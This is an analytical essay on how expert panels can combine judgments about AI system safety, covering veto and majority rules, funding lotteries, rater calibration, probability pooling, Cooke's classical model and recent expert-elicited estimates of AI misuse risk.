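When experts share half their errors, the majority rule does only slightly worse, but the veto misses about 13 times as many unsafe systems as before. Adding experts would not help much. With a hundred experts, the veto would still miss the 10% of unsafe systems that everyone misjudges, and it would fail almost every safe system.

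Which rule is better also depends on how common unsafe systems are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 10 out of 100 systems are unsafe and errors are independent, switching from a majority to a veto stops about one more unsafe system from passing but wrongly fails about 35 more safe ones. The veto is worth it if releasing an unsafe system is more than 36 times as bad as failing a safe one, or 72 times as bad if half the errors are shared. The harm could easily be that much greater for help with biological weapons, but it probably isn't for an answer that merely lacks a disclaimer.

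The case for a veto also depends on what happens to a system that fails. If failing only means another week of testing, a wrongful failure does little harm, and a veto is much easier to justify than if failing cancels the release.

The EU's scientific panel needs a simple majority, at least 31 of its 60 members, to take its most serious step, a "qualified alert" that formally warns the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission justifies this threshold by the possible consequences for the model's provider. If all 60 members judged independently, such a large majority would almost never be wrong. But the Commission can assign a task to one lead member and two contributors, and only those three can see information that a provider supplied in confidence for that task. The other 57 may have to rely on what the three tell them, so the panel may be closer to three independent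 experts than to 60.

In 2021, NeurIPS used a more selective rule for papers on which its two committees disagreed. Beygelzimer and colleagues accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected only four of the 203 disputed papers for this reason. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference accepted the papers on conditions that both committees set.

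A safety panel could give more weight to specific objections. If one expert describes a way to get round a safeguard, the developer would have to deal with it before release, even if everyone else voted to pass. A low score without a stated reason would count only as one vote. This should reduce wrongful failures, because other experts can check a specific objection. However, the panel could miss dangers that an expert senses but can't yet describe, so it may want to take unexplained doubts seriously too when the risks are most severe.

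### What to do when a panel is split

The best response to a split panel depends on why it split. If two biologists disagree about whether a novice could carry out a plan, they may be able to agree on a harmless test that would settle the question. The organiser should ask both beforehand which result would change their minds, since otherwise each may interpret the result as support for their existing view. But no test can settle a disagreement about whether a risk is acceptable.

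A second panel is useful when the disagreement looks like noise. Suppose three experts decide the cases they agree on unanimously, and a new panel of three decides the rest by majority. If each expert is independently wrong 20% of the time, the error rate falls to 5.8%, from 10.4% when one panel decides every case by majority. The organiser needs the second panel in 48% of cases. If all six experts share about half the errors, the rate falls only from 13% to 11%. Choosing experts with different training and giving them direct access to the evidence therefore helps, because it can reduce shared errors.

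Sending only split cases to a second panel also means trusting every unanimous verdict, but unanimous committees at NeurIPS sometimes reached opposite decisions on the same paper. An organiser could look for such conflicts by also sending the second panel a random sample of unanimous cases.

A safety margin reduces the risk of passing an unsafe system and doesn't require a second panel. In the example with a typical error of 1.1 points, suppose a system needs a true score of at least 6 to be safe enough. If the panel requires an average of 7.8 instead of 6, a system with a true score of exactly 6 will pass about 5% of the time instead of half the time. But a system with a true score of 8 will fail more than 40% of the time. Using 12 experts instead of three would halve the typical error, so the panel could require 6.9 for the same protection. A margin based on the experts' disagreement does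 not protect against an error they all share.

Developers can set such a margin before they know the scores. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition of the EU code for general-purpose AI, contains a commitment to specify an acceptable level of risk and use it to decide whether to continue developing, releasing or using a model. The code also calls for a safety margin that allows for limitations in the evaluations. Noise among the experts is one such limitation, and a developer that has measured it can use the measurement to set the margin.

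Publishing the spread of scores lets outsiders see which verdicts could easily have gone the other way, though it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. Scores of 3, 3 and 0 have the same average as 2, 2 and 2, but the two sets call for different responses. In the first case, someone should find out why the third expert disagreed. In the second, it may be more useful to ask whether all three experts saw the same incomplete evidence. A developer can usually publish the scores, the pass-or-fail threshold and the smallest change in scores that would have reversed the decision, without including names or dangerous details.

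### Why research funders draw lots

Some research funders settle close decisions partly by lottery. In most such schemes, reviewers first score proposals, and only those near the funding line enter the lottery, according to *Review of peer review* (2023), a report commissioned by UKRI, Britain's main public research funder. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using such a partial lottery in 2013.

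Funders differ in which proposals they include in a lottery. The British Academy draws lots among all applications that meet its quality threshold, about 60% of the total. The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the funding line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the rest for the remaining money.

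Partial lotteries spare panels from arguing over tiny differences. They may also reduce bias, but the evidence is weak. *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) examined a scheme in which Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) funds the top-rated proposals and draws lots among the next group. Gaps in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were smaller than under the earlier schemes, but the changes were not statistically significant. Part of the improvement was luck, since a typical draw would have left gaps of about 4, 12 and 8 percentage points, while the actual draw left about 2, 9 and 7. A lottery also can't correct any bias in how reviewers decide which proposals enter it, and NERC found that even a draw among all fundable proposals could not have reduced the gaps much.

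The British Academy saw a larger change in who applied. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 per round. Researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. The two shares rose by about the same amount, so the main effect may have been to encourage more of these researchers to apply. Thomas, Barnett and Emond's *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy* also finds a disproportionate rise in Asian applicants. Both compare periods before and after the switch to partial randomisation, so other causes are possible. The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know how the research turned out.

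The UK Metascience Unit concluded from its own simulations and trials that there is not enough evidence to call partial lotteries highly effective. In *Metascience comes of age*, Coe raises the more basic objection that if a gap of 0.2 marks is too small to matter, one could say the same of one mark, or ten.

The answer depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose the gap between two proposals' scores has a typical error of 1.5 marks, and the funder knows nothing else about them. The higher-scoring proposal then has about a 55% chance of being better if the gap is 0.2 marks, about 75% if it is one mark, and over 99% if it is five marks. Coe is right that even a small gap contains some information, but a 55% chance may not justify an hour of debate.

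Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove a stronger version of this objection. If a funder has a complete probability model of how review scores relate to quality, some fixed choice always has an expected value at least as high as any lottery's. This is because a lottery's expected value is a weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes, and an average can't be higher than the best of them.

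But funders rarely have such a model. They may know only that two proposals' plausible ranges overlap, not how likely either is to be better. If a funder with one grant always chooses proposal A, then in the worst case B is better and the funder has no chance of choosing it. Tossing a coin gives a 50% chance of funding the better proposal, whichever it is. A lottery is therefore reasonable for a funder that wants to guard against the worst case.

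### Why chance does not suit a release decision

That argument fails for a dangerous AI system, because the developer does not have to release it. A funding lottery always gives money to a proposal that reviewers considered good enough, whereas deciding a release by lottery might lead to a catastrophe that mostly harms people who had no say in the decision.

Suppose releasing a system has a value of 5 if it is safe and −100 if it isn't, and withholding it has a value of 0. If there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, releasing it has an expected value of −5.5 (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100). Deciding by coin toss has an expected value of −2.75, which is better than releasing it but worse than withholding it. If the chance is only 2%, the expected value is 2.9 for releasing it and 1.45 for the coin toss. The coin toss is never the best choice. It isn't the best protection against the worst case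 either, because it only halves the probability of harm, while withholding the system avoids the harm.

A lottery would also throw away useful information. When safety experts disagree about whether a weapon plan would work, their disagreement is a reason to investigate. A lottery instead lets panellists "agree to disagree" and leave the choice to chance, which the UK Metascience Unit, quoted in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026), sees as an advantage.

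Funders can also use a lottery to study the effects of funding. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, treated New Zealand's lottery as a randomised trial and compared the later output of winners and losers among 88 researchers. A developer could test whether its panel's doubts were justified in the same way only by releasing some of the systems that the panel considered possibly dangerous.

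One lesson from lottery design does apply to safety. Most partial lotteries replace one sharp cutoff with two, and a small change in score can still matter a great deal at either. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues, eight proposals compete for two grants. The best proposal wins automatically, and the next two each have a 50% chance of the other grant. If one reviewer raises the fourth-best proposal's score by a point, it enters the draw and its chance jumps from zero to a third. In real data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss funder, changing one review by one point could shift a candidate's chance by more than 30 percentage points. Goldberg and colleagues propose making the chance of selection rise gradually with the score, so that no single review has such a large effect.

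A developer can do the same with precautions instead of probabilities. It could add monitoring at one score, limit access to vetted users at a higher one and withhold the model at an even higher one. A small error by the panel would then usually change how strict the precautions are, rather than decide between full release and no release. Anthropic's restrictions on some of Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities were a similar intermediate step.

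Random selection can also help in choosing reviewers. Some computer science conferences partly randomise which reviewers get which papers, so that a dishonest author can't count on getting a friendly one. A regulator could draw a safety panel partly at random from a pool of qualified experts, so that a developer couldn't pick people it expected to be lenient.

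## Which ways of combining expert scores and probabilities reduce error?

The formula for combining a panel's scores can determine whether a system passes. In this invented example, five experts score four answers for safety from 0 to 10, where 10 is safest, and the pass mark is 6. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest scores and averages the other three.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
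|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Answer 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5.8 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Answer 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8.2 | 9 | 8.7 |
| Answer 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 4 | 4.3 |

Expert E is strict and gives every answer 3 points less than A does. Expert D mostly agrees with A, B and C, but gives answer 2 a score of 1. Answers 1 and 2 fail if the organiser uses the mean but pass with the median or the trimmed mean.

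The right result for answer 2 depends on why D gave it a 1. If D misread the answer, the median protects the panel from the mistake. But D may have recognised working instructions for an attack that the others missed. The median would then hide the most important thing anyone on the panel knew, because it would be 7 whether D gave the answer a 1 or a 7.

The median is also somewhat less precise than the mean when there are no outliers. If five experts make independent errors that follow a bell curve, the median's average squared error is about 43% larger than the mean's, while the trimmed mean's is about 14% larger. The trimmed mean is therefore a reasonable compromise, but an organiser should ask why a score is unusually low before leaving it out.

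Evidence from ICLR, a machine learning conference, suggests that bringing outlying scores closer to the rest can make decisions worse. ICLR reviewers can change their scores after authors reply. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that in 2025 reviewers raised 30% of scores and lowered only 1.5%, and that most of the raised scores had been well below those of the paper's other reviewers. Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated the same changes without giving reviewers any new information about the papers. In the simulation, reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61% to 58%. The actual changes may have done better, because authors' replies can correct reviewers' mistakes.

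### Removing strictness step by step

Instead of leaving out a strict expert's scores, an organiser can estimate how strict the expert is and adjust for it. In the table, this takes three steps:

1. Average each expert's scores. A, B and C each average 6.75, D averages 5.25 and E averages 3.75.
2. Subtract the overall average of 5.85. A, B and C are 0.9 points above it, D is 0.6 below and E is 2.1 below.
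3. Remove these differences from the scores. For answer 1, E's 3 rises to 5.1 and A's 6 falls to 5.1.

Each answer's mean score stays the same, because the adjustments cancel out when all experts have scored all answers. Answer 1 still fails with a mean of 5.6. The correction puts the experts on a common scale, but it treats the panel's average strictness as the right standard. It can also change the median, and here it lowers the median for answer 1 from 6 to 5.1.

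D's one very low score also makes D look stricter than average, even though D's other scores are close to A's. An organiser can reduce this problem by using the median difference between two experts' scores instead of the average. D's scores differ from A's by 0, −7, 0 and 1, so the median difference is 0.

The correction is most useful when different experts score different answers. Suppose A alone gives a fifth answer a 7, and E alone gives a sixth answer a 5. E was 3 points stricter than A on the four answers they shared, so E's 5 corresponds to an 8 from A, and the sixth answer is probably the safer one. Whether either passes depends on whose standard the organiser uses:

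| Standard | Answer 5 | Answer 6 | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A's | 7 | 8 | Both |
| Halfway between A's and E's | 5.5 | 6.5 | Only answer 6 |
| Expert E's | 4 | 5 | Neither |

The scores cannot show which standard is right. People have to decide that, for example by agreeing on an answer that should barely pass and checking how each expert scores it.

### Why raters have to score some of the same items

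If A and E had no answers in common, E's lower scores could mean that E was stricter or E's answers were more dangerous. Adjusting each expert's scores separately does not solve this. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulates a conference where each reviewer scores three papers, and one of the methods it compares subtracts the reviewer's average and divides by the standard deviation. If a safety panel did this, an expert who scored three dangerous answers 1, 2 and 3 and an expert who scored three harmless answers 7, 8 and 9 would both end up with −1, 0 and 1.

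A few answers scored by both experts may not be enough to estimate how much the two differ in strictness. If each expert's scores vary by about 1.5 points for other reasons, the estimate is typically off by 1.1 points with four shared answers and by 0.5 with 16. Two experts can also be compared through a third who shares answers with both, but the errors in the two comparisons then add up. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) therefore treats the assignment of reviewers to papers as part of the correction problem. Some of the other methods it describes use only each reviewer's ranking of the papers. These methods need no assumption about how reviewers use the scale, but a developer cannot use them to determine whether any answer is safe enough to pass.

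In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Papers on different topics go to groups of reviewers that overlap only partly and without planning, and ICLR has no designed procedure for putting the groups' scores on one scale. Among papers with an average score of about 5 in 2026, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by 6 percentage points. Some of this difference is chance, and Xu and colleagues cannot tell how much of the rest comes from stricter reviewers, better papers or different standards among the area chairs who make the decisions. If every group had reviewed some of the same papers, the organisers could at least have estimated the differences in strictness.

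Nobody can correct Anthropic's uplift ratings for strictness either, because each expert rates only their own work with the model.

### When a strict rater is right

The correction assumes that an expert who consistently gives lower scores is using the scale differently. But E may be the only specialist in a technique that all four answers explain. E's low scores would then be a justified warning, and the correction would remove it.

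Correcting for strictness can also remove a principle. In Jafari and colleagues' study, rater C's rule was that answers should state explicitly that they come from an AI. The correction would in effect drop this requirement, even though no one had decided it was unimportant.

An organiser can partly separate these cases by adding answers known to be harmless. A generally strict expert will give these low scores too, unlike a specialist who has seen a real danger in the other answers. The organiser still has to ask for reasons to identify a principle like C's, because C would also mark down a harmless answer without a reminder.

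### Models for grades and categories

Subtracting averages treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, and it can produce scores above the top of the scale. Many-facet Rasch models, which examiners use for speaking and writing tests, avoid this by working with odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not). For a pass-or-fail judgment, the model is

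log(odds of a pass) = safety of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − strictness of the expert

If an answer's safety is one unit above the difficulty of the criterion, an expert of average strictness passes it 73% of the time, an expert one unit stricter 50%, and an expert two units stricter 27%. For a scale with several grades, the model adds a separate term for each step from one grade to the next. Analysts can use it to find scores that fit the model badly, such as D's score of 1, and ask about them. But it usually assumes that an expert is equally strict with every answer, so it does not remove pattern noise.

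In peer review, each reviewer often scores only a few proposals, which makes strictness hard to estimate. A Bayesian hierarchical model treats reviewers as members of a group and moves uncertain estimates of their strictness towards the group's average. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, reviewers' strictness had a variance of 0.24 and their personal opinions had a variance of 1.27. If a reviewer scores four papers of known quality and is one point too low on average, the best estimate of the reviewer's strictness is 0.24 / (0.24 + 1.27/4), or about 0.4 points. With 40 papers, the estimate would be about 0.9 points.

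Johnson (2008), in *Statistical analysis of the National Institutes of Health peer review system*, applied a model of this general kind to grant scores and estimated that correcting them would change 25% of the pool of funded proposals. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Erratum for Fang and Casadevall, Research Funding*, report that the data covered 18,959 proposals and 14,041 reviewers. They describe the effect as about 25% of funding decisions, which probably overstates it. If the NIH funds a fifth of proposals and a quarter of those lose their place, 5 in 100 proposals lose funding and another 5 gain it, so about 10% of decisions change. Johnson's estimate also doesn't show whether the new list would be better, which would require an independent measure of the proposals' quality.

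Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 for cases where experts choose categories instead of giving scores. It first treats the majority's label for each item as correct and calculates how often each expert makes each kind of mistake. It then uses these error rates to calculate the probability of each label, uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

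Suppose expert A calls 90% of dangerous answers dangerous, but also 10% of safe ones. Experts B and C each call 60% of dangerous answers dangerous, and 40% of safe ones. A calls an answer dangerous, while B and C call it safe. A's verdict multiplies the odds of danger by 9 (0.9 / 0.1), and B's and C's each multiply them by two-thirds (0.4 / 0.6), so the three verdicts together multiply the odds by 4. If half of all answers are dangerous, this one has an 80% chance of being dangerous, although the majority called it safe. If only 10% are dangerous, the chance is 31%.

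However, the method estimates accuracy from agreement, and it assumes that experts make mistakes independently. If B and C share a misconception, they will often agree with each other, and the method may rate A as the inaccurate one. It would then give less weight to A's warnings when the panel needed them. Including some answers whose correct labels are known reduces this risk.

### What score correction has achieved at conferences

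The organisers of NeurIPS have corrected scores for reviewers' strictness since at least 2005, according to Cortes and Lawrence. The two experiments with duplicate committees show that this has not made decisions repeatable. Even a perfect correction would have reduced the noise variance of a single 2014 NeurIPS score only from 1.51 to 1.27, which is equivalent to having 19% more reviewers. The correction is worth making if it requires no extra resources, but it would help less than adding a fourth reviewer to a panel of three.

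Correcting for differences in strictness may help more in other settings. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), people graded reviews instead of papers. The variance from graders' strictness was 0.43 times the variance in the reviews' true quality, and the variance from graders' personal opinions was 1.47 times. Removing the differences in strictness would reduce error as much as adding 29% more graders.

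*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) tested a different correction, using 1,342 rankings that authors gave of their own papers at another machine learning conference. The method adjusts the review scores as little as possible to make them consistent with the author's ranking. If an author ranks three papers from best to worst and reviewers give them 5, 7 and 3, the corrected scores are 6, 6 and 3. This reduced the estimated error of the scores, especially for authors with many papers, but it depends on honest rankings. A developer could rank its own models by how dangerous they are, but it might want the model it is about to release to look safest.

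When a rating scale has too few levels, some information is lost and cannot be recovered after scoring. For its 2027 conference, ICLR reduced its scale from six levels to four, and papers received about three reviews each. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of that conference, 21% of papers had an average score exactly at the acceptance cutoff. Ranking papers by a statistical estimate of their quality recovered little of the lost information, because reviewers had given the same score to papers they might have separated on a finer scale. Anthropic's experts also used a scale with only four levels, from 0 to 3, to rate the feasibility of their scenarios.

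### Pooling probabilities

The choice of average matters most when experts give small probabilities. For example, three experts might put the chance that a model enables a major cyberattack at 2%, 10% and 30%.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (2 + 10 + 30) / 3 | 14% |
| Median | The middle value | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of (2/98 × 10/90 × 30/70) = 0.099, then 0.099 / 1.099 | 9% |

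If the developer's limit were 12%, only the arithmetic mean would be above it.

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if one of the experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. It also keeps one very low estimate from cancelling out higher ones. If the most optimistic expert said 0.01% instead of 2%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 14% to 13%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 9% to 1.7%. An expert who said 0% would bring the geometric mean to zero, whatever the others said. The geometric mean makes more sense when very low probabilities reflect strong evidence rather than overconfidence, but a safety panel can rarely be sure that they do.

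Averages can also be too cautious. Suppose an event happens in half of similar cases, and two experts with independent evidence each put its probability at 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they justify a probability of 84%, but the average is 70%. If both experts relied on the same evidence, 70% would be right.

Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled probability further from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power above 1. It helps when experts have different evidence and an organiser has enough past forecasts to choose a suitable power. When they have the same evidence, it makes the result overconfident.

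Extremising away from 50% can be dangerous for rare events because it lowers every estimate below 50%. With a power of 1.5, it would lower the 9% in the table to 3%. Suppose a type of attack normally has a 1% chance of success, and two experts with independent evidence about a new model each estimate 10%. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so the combined estimate should be 55%, but extremising away from 50% would push it below 10%. An organiser therefore has to extremise away from the base rate, and nobody has a reliable one for the most serious AI risks.

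### Weighting experts by their record

Equal weights give a careless expert as much influence as a good one. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they answer seed questions. The organiser knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

For each question, experts usually give three numbers. They think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. As Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out, the organiser measures the departure from these shares with

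T = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the actual share of true answers that fall in a range, and p is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large.

The information score is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. For each question, the organiser adds up p × ln(p / r) over the ranges, where p is the probability assigned to a range and r is the share of the possible values it covers, then averages these sums over all questions. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Experts with a calibration score below a cut-off get no weight. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

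The table shows three invented experts who answered 20 seed questions. Their 90% intervals are centred on the middle of the possible values, and there is no cut-off.

| Expert | True answers in each range | Width of 90% interval | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 40% of possible values | 0.62 | 0.55 | 80% |
| G | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 20% |
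| H | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20% | 0.0001 | 1.15 | 0.04% |

H gives the most precise answers, but half of the true values are outside H's 90% intervals, so H has almost no influence. Poor calibration is common among real experts. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used the classical model.

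The organiser then uses the weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging their three numbers instead can give absurd results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. In a real study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the middle estimates of the averaged distributions were close to 200.

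### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

In early results, the classical model's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, and measured success with the formula the model uses to assign weights.

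A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the forecasts. The first such tests gave mixed results. In one, the classical model did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights in each of 33 newer studies, and performance weights did better in 26. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

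Performance weights did better because they produced more precise forecasts, not better calibrated ones. On questions that had not helped to set the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.50. Performance weights also helped much more when a panel included at least one excellent expert. Both tests used the classical model's own measure, and Cooke, who invented the model, took part in both. However, an earlier analysis by other researchers used a simpler measure and also favoured performance weights, finding that the true value was closer to the performance-weighted middle estimate in 74% of comparisons.

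Cooke and colleagues' results suggest that asking experts for their uncertainty reduces error more than choosing how to weight them. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as averaging their whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as averaging the distributions with performance weights. Switching from middle estimates to distributions reduced the error by about 32%, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by about 12%. Together, the two changes reduced the error by about 39%. Cooke and colleagues report a 65% reduction, but 65% is how much larger the error was with middle estimates than with performance-weighted distributions.

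The strongest criticism is that studies use too few seed questions. The newer studies in Colson and Cooke's test had between 7 and 17. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke and colleagues reply that experts' performance is not just luck. When they randomly exchanged answers between the experts on each panel, the resulting artificial experts differed much less in performance than the real ones. This shows that some experts are better than others, but a short test can still give a particular expert the wrong weight.

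Seed questions may also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. If several depend on the same unexpected event, such as a war or a jump in oil prices, even a well-calibrated expert can get them all wrong. Calleo found that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the invented example were equivalent to 12 independent ones, the calibration scores would rise to 0.79, 0.30 and 0.007, and the weights would change to 64%, 35% and 1%, nearly doubling G's influence.

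### Seed questions for AI safety

An organiser could ask safety experts to predict the results of tests that a developer has finished but not yet published. For example, they could estimate a new model's score on a virology test, the number of critical failures in protocols that biologists wrote with its help, or the share of novices who completed a laboratory task. The organiser could check the predictions immediately, without waiting for a real attack.

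These questions would need to cover several models, fields and kinds of test. If they all concerned one unexpectedly capable model, every expert might underestimate it on every question, and the organiser would learn little more than from a single question. Experts who had worked for the developer might also have already heard the test results.

It is less clear whether an expert who predicts test results well can also predict harm. An expert may know how models perform on hacking exercises but know little about how criminal groups work. Seed questions about past attacks, such as how large the typical ransom was or how long victims took to notice, would test knowledge of criminal groups. Seed questions cannot directly test an estimate of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

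Performance weights are also unnecessary if the experts are about equally good. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's method to weight the language models in a panel. Equal weights were competitive when every model was strong, and Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some models were unreliable.

### Recent estimates of AI risk

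The best-documented attempts to pool expert probabilities about AI risk have not used performance weights. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated how much AI could increase the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. In one scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan. Righetti estimated that, without new precautions, this would raise the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

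This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis and may have stayed close to its numbers. Their estimates were also very uncertain. In the AI scenario, they expected 8,000 deaths a year, with a range from 550 to 250,000. The ends of this range are the medians of the reviewers' own lower and upper limits, so the range shows how uncertain a typical reviewer was and could exclude the estimate of a reviewer who considered the risk far higher.

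SaferAI has tried to turn test results into estimates of damage from cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each combining the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts worked on only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because even that could require 50 estimates from each expert.

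The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The experts also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of their estimates from the group's average was 0.8 for one expert but 0.08 for another, whose ranges were hardly any wider when their estimates were far from the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions.

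The simulation gives all experts equal weight. It picks one expert at random, uses that expert's estimates for the whole model, and repeats this many times. Averaging each quantity separately can give a very different result. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 1,000 attacks with a 1% chance. They predict 1 and 10 successful attacks, so the average is 5.5. Averaging the inputs first gives 505 attacks with a 5.5% chance of success, or about 28 successful attacks, far more than either expert predicted.

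*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes SaferAI's approach, includes a small test of whether an expert was paying attention. The researchers gave a reviewer 12 probabilities to check, after deliberately falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. Other panels could easily copy this check, but the test involved only one person and does not show how accurate the reviewer's own estimates were.

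### Two groups, two answers

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot study by SaferAI, shows that a formula for combining estimates can do little when experts disagree about what the evidence means. Experts estimated the chance that a cybercrime group could create and deploy malware with the help of a language model. The researchers told them the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and repeated the question for five tasks of increasing difficulty. Of the 20 experts invited, seven completed the study, and the researchers excluded two of those for misunderstanding the question.

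The remaining five had worked in two groups, which discussed each task separately. For the hardest task, which took the fastest human team five and a half hours, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%. The two in the other group both said 38%. The arithmetic mean is 58%, the geometric mean of odds gives 59% and the median is 70%. If one of the three had agreed with the smaller group, the median would have fallen to 38%.

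The averaged result of 58% does not match any expert's view. The first group thought that a model able to solve such hard tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that isolated exercises provide little evidence about real malware development, which is messier. A trial in which people try to develop harmless test software with and without the model could help settle this disagreement, and would be more useful than another way of averaging. Because the experts in each group had discussed their reasons with each other, the five estimates may contain little more independent information than two.

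All five could also be wrong in the same direction. The researchers told everyone that the attackers had a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from forecasters in another study. If the true figure were 5%, everyone would probably have started too high, and every average would contain the error. Fixing this requires better evidence about the starting figure. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimate for each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Presenting the tasks in a different order to each expert would address this.

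Averaging is even less suitable when experts disagree about principles. Suppose two experts agree that releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but one would accept a risk of up to 5% for its benefits and the other only 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of their limits is 2.55%, which would allow the release, while the geometric mean is about 0.7%, which would forbid it. An organiser who chose between these formulas would be making a moral decision about how much risk to accept.

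## Do rubrics, training and discussion make panels more consistent?

When experts disagree, organisers often ask them to discuss it. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of discussion by having four panels assess applications from the same pool of 25, all originally written for the NIH. On each panel, three reviewers first scored each application separately, from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the half of its applications with the best average scores. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the rest of the panel also scored the application. Most of the 42 reviewers described the meetings as very similar or identical to real NIH ones.

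| Krippendorff's alpha | Within a panel | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, all applications | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Before discussion, only the applications that panels went on to discuss | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| After discussion, three assigned reviewers | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| After discussion, whole panel | 0.67 | −0.05 |

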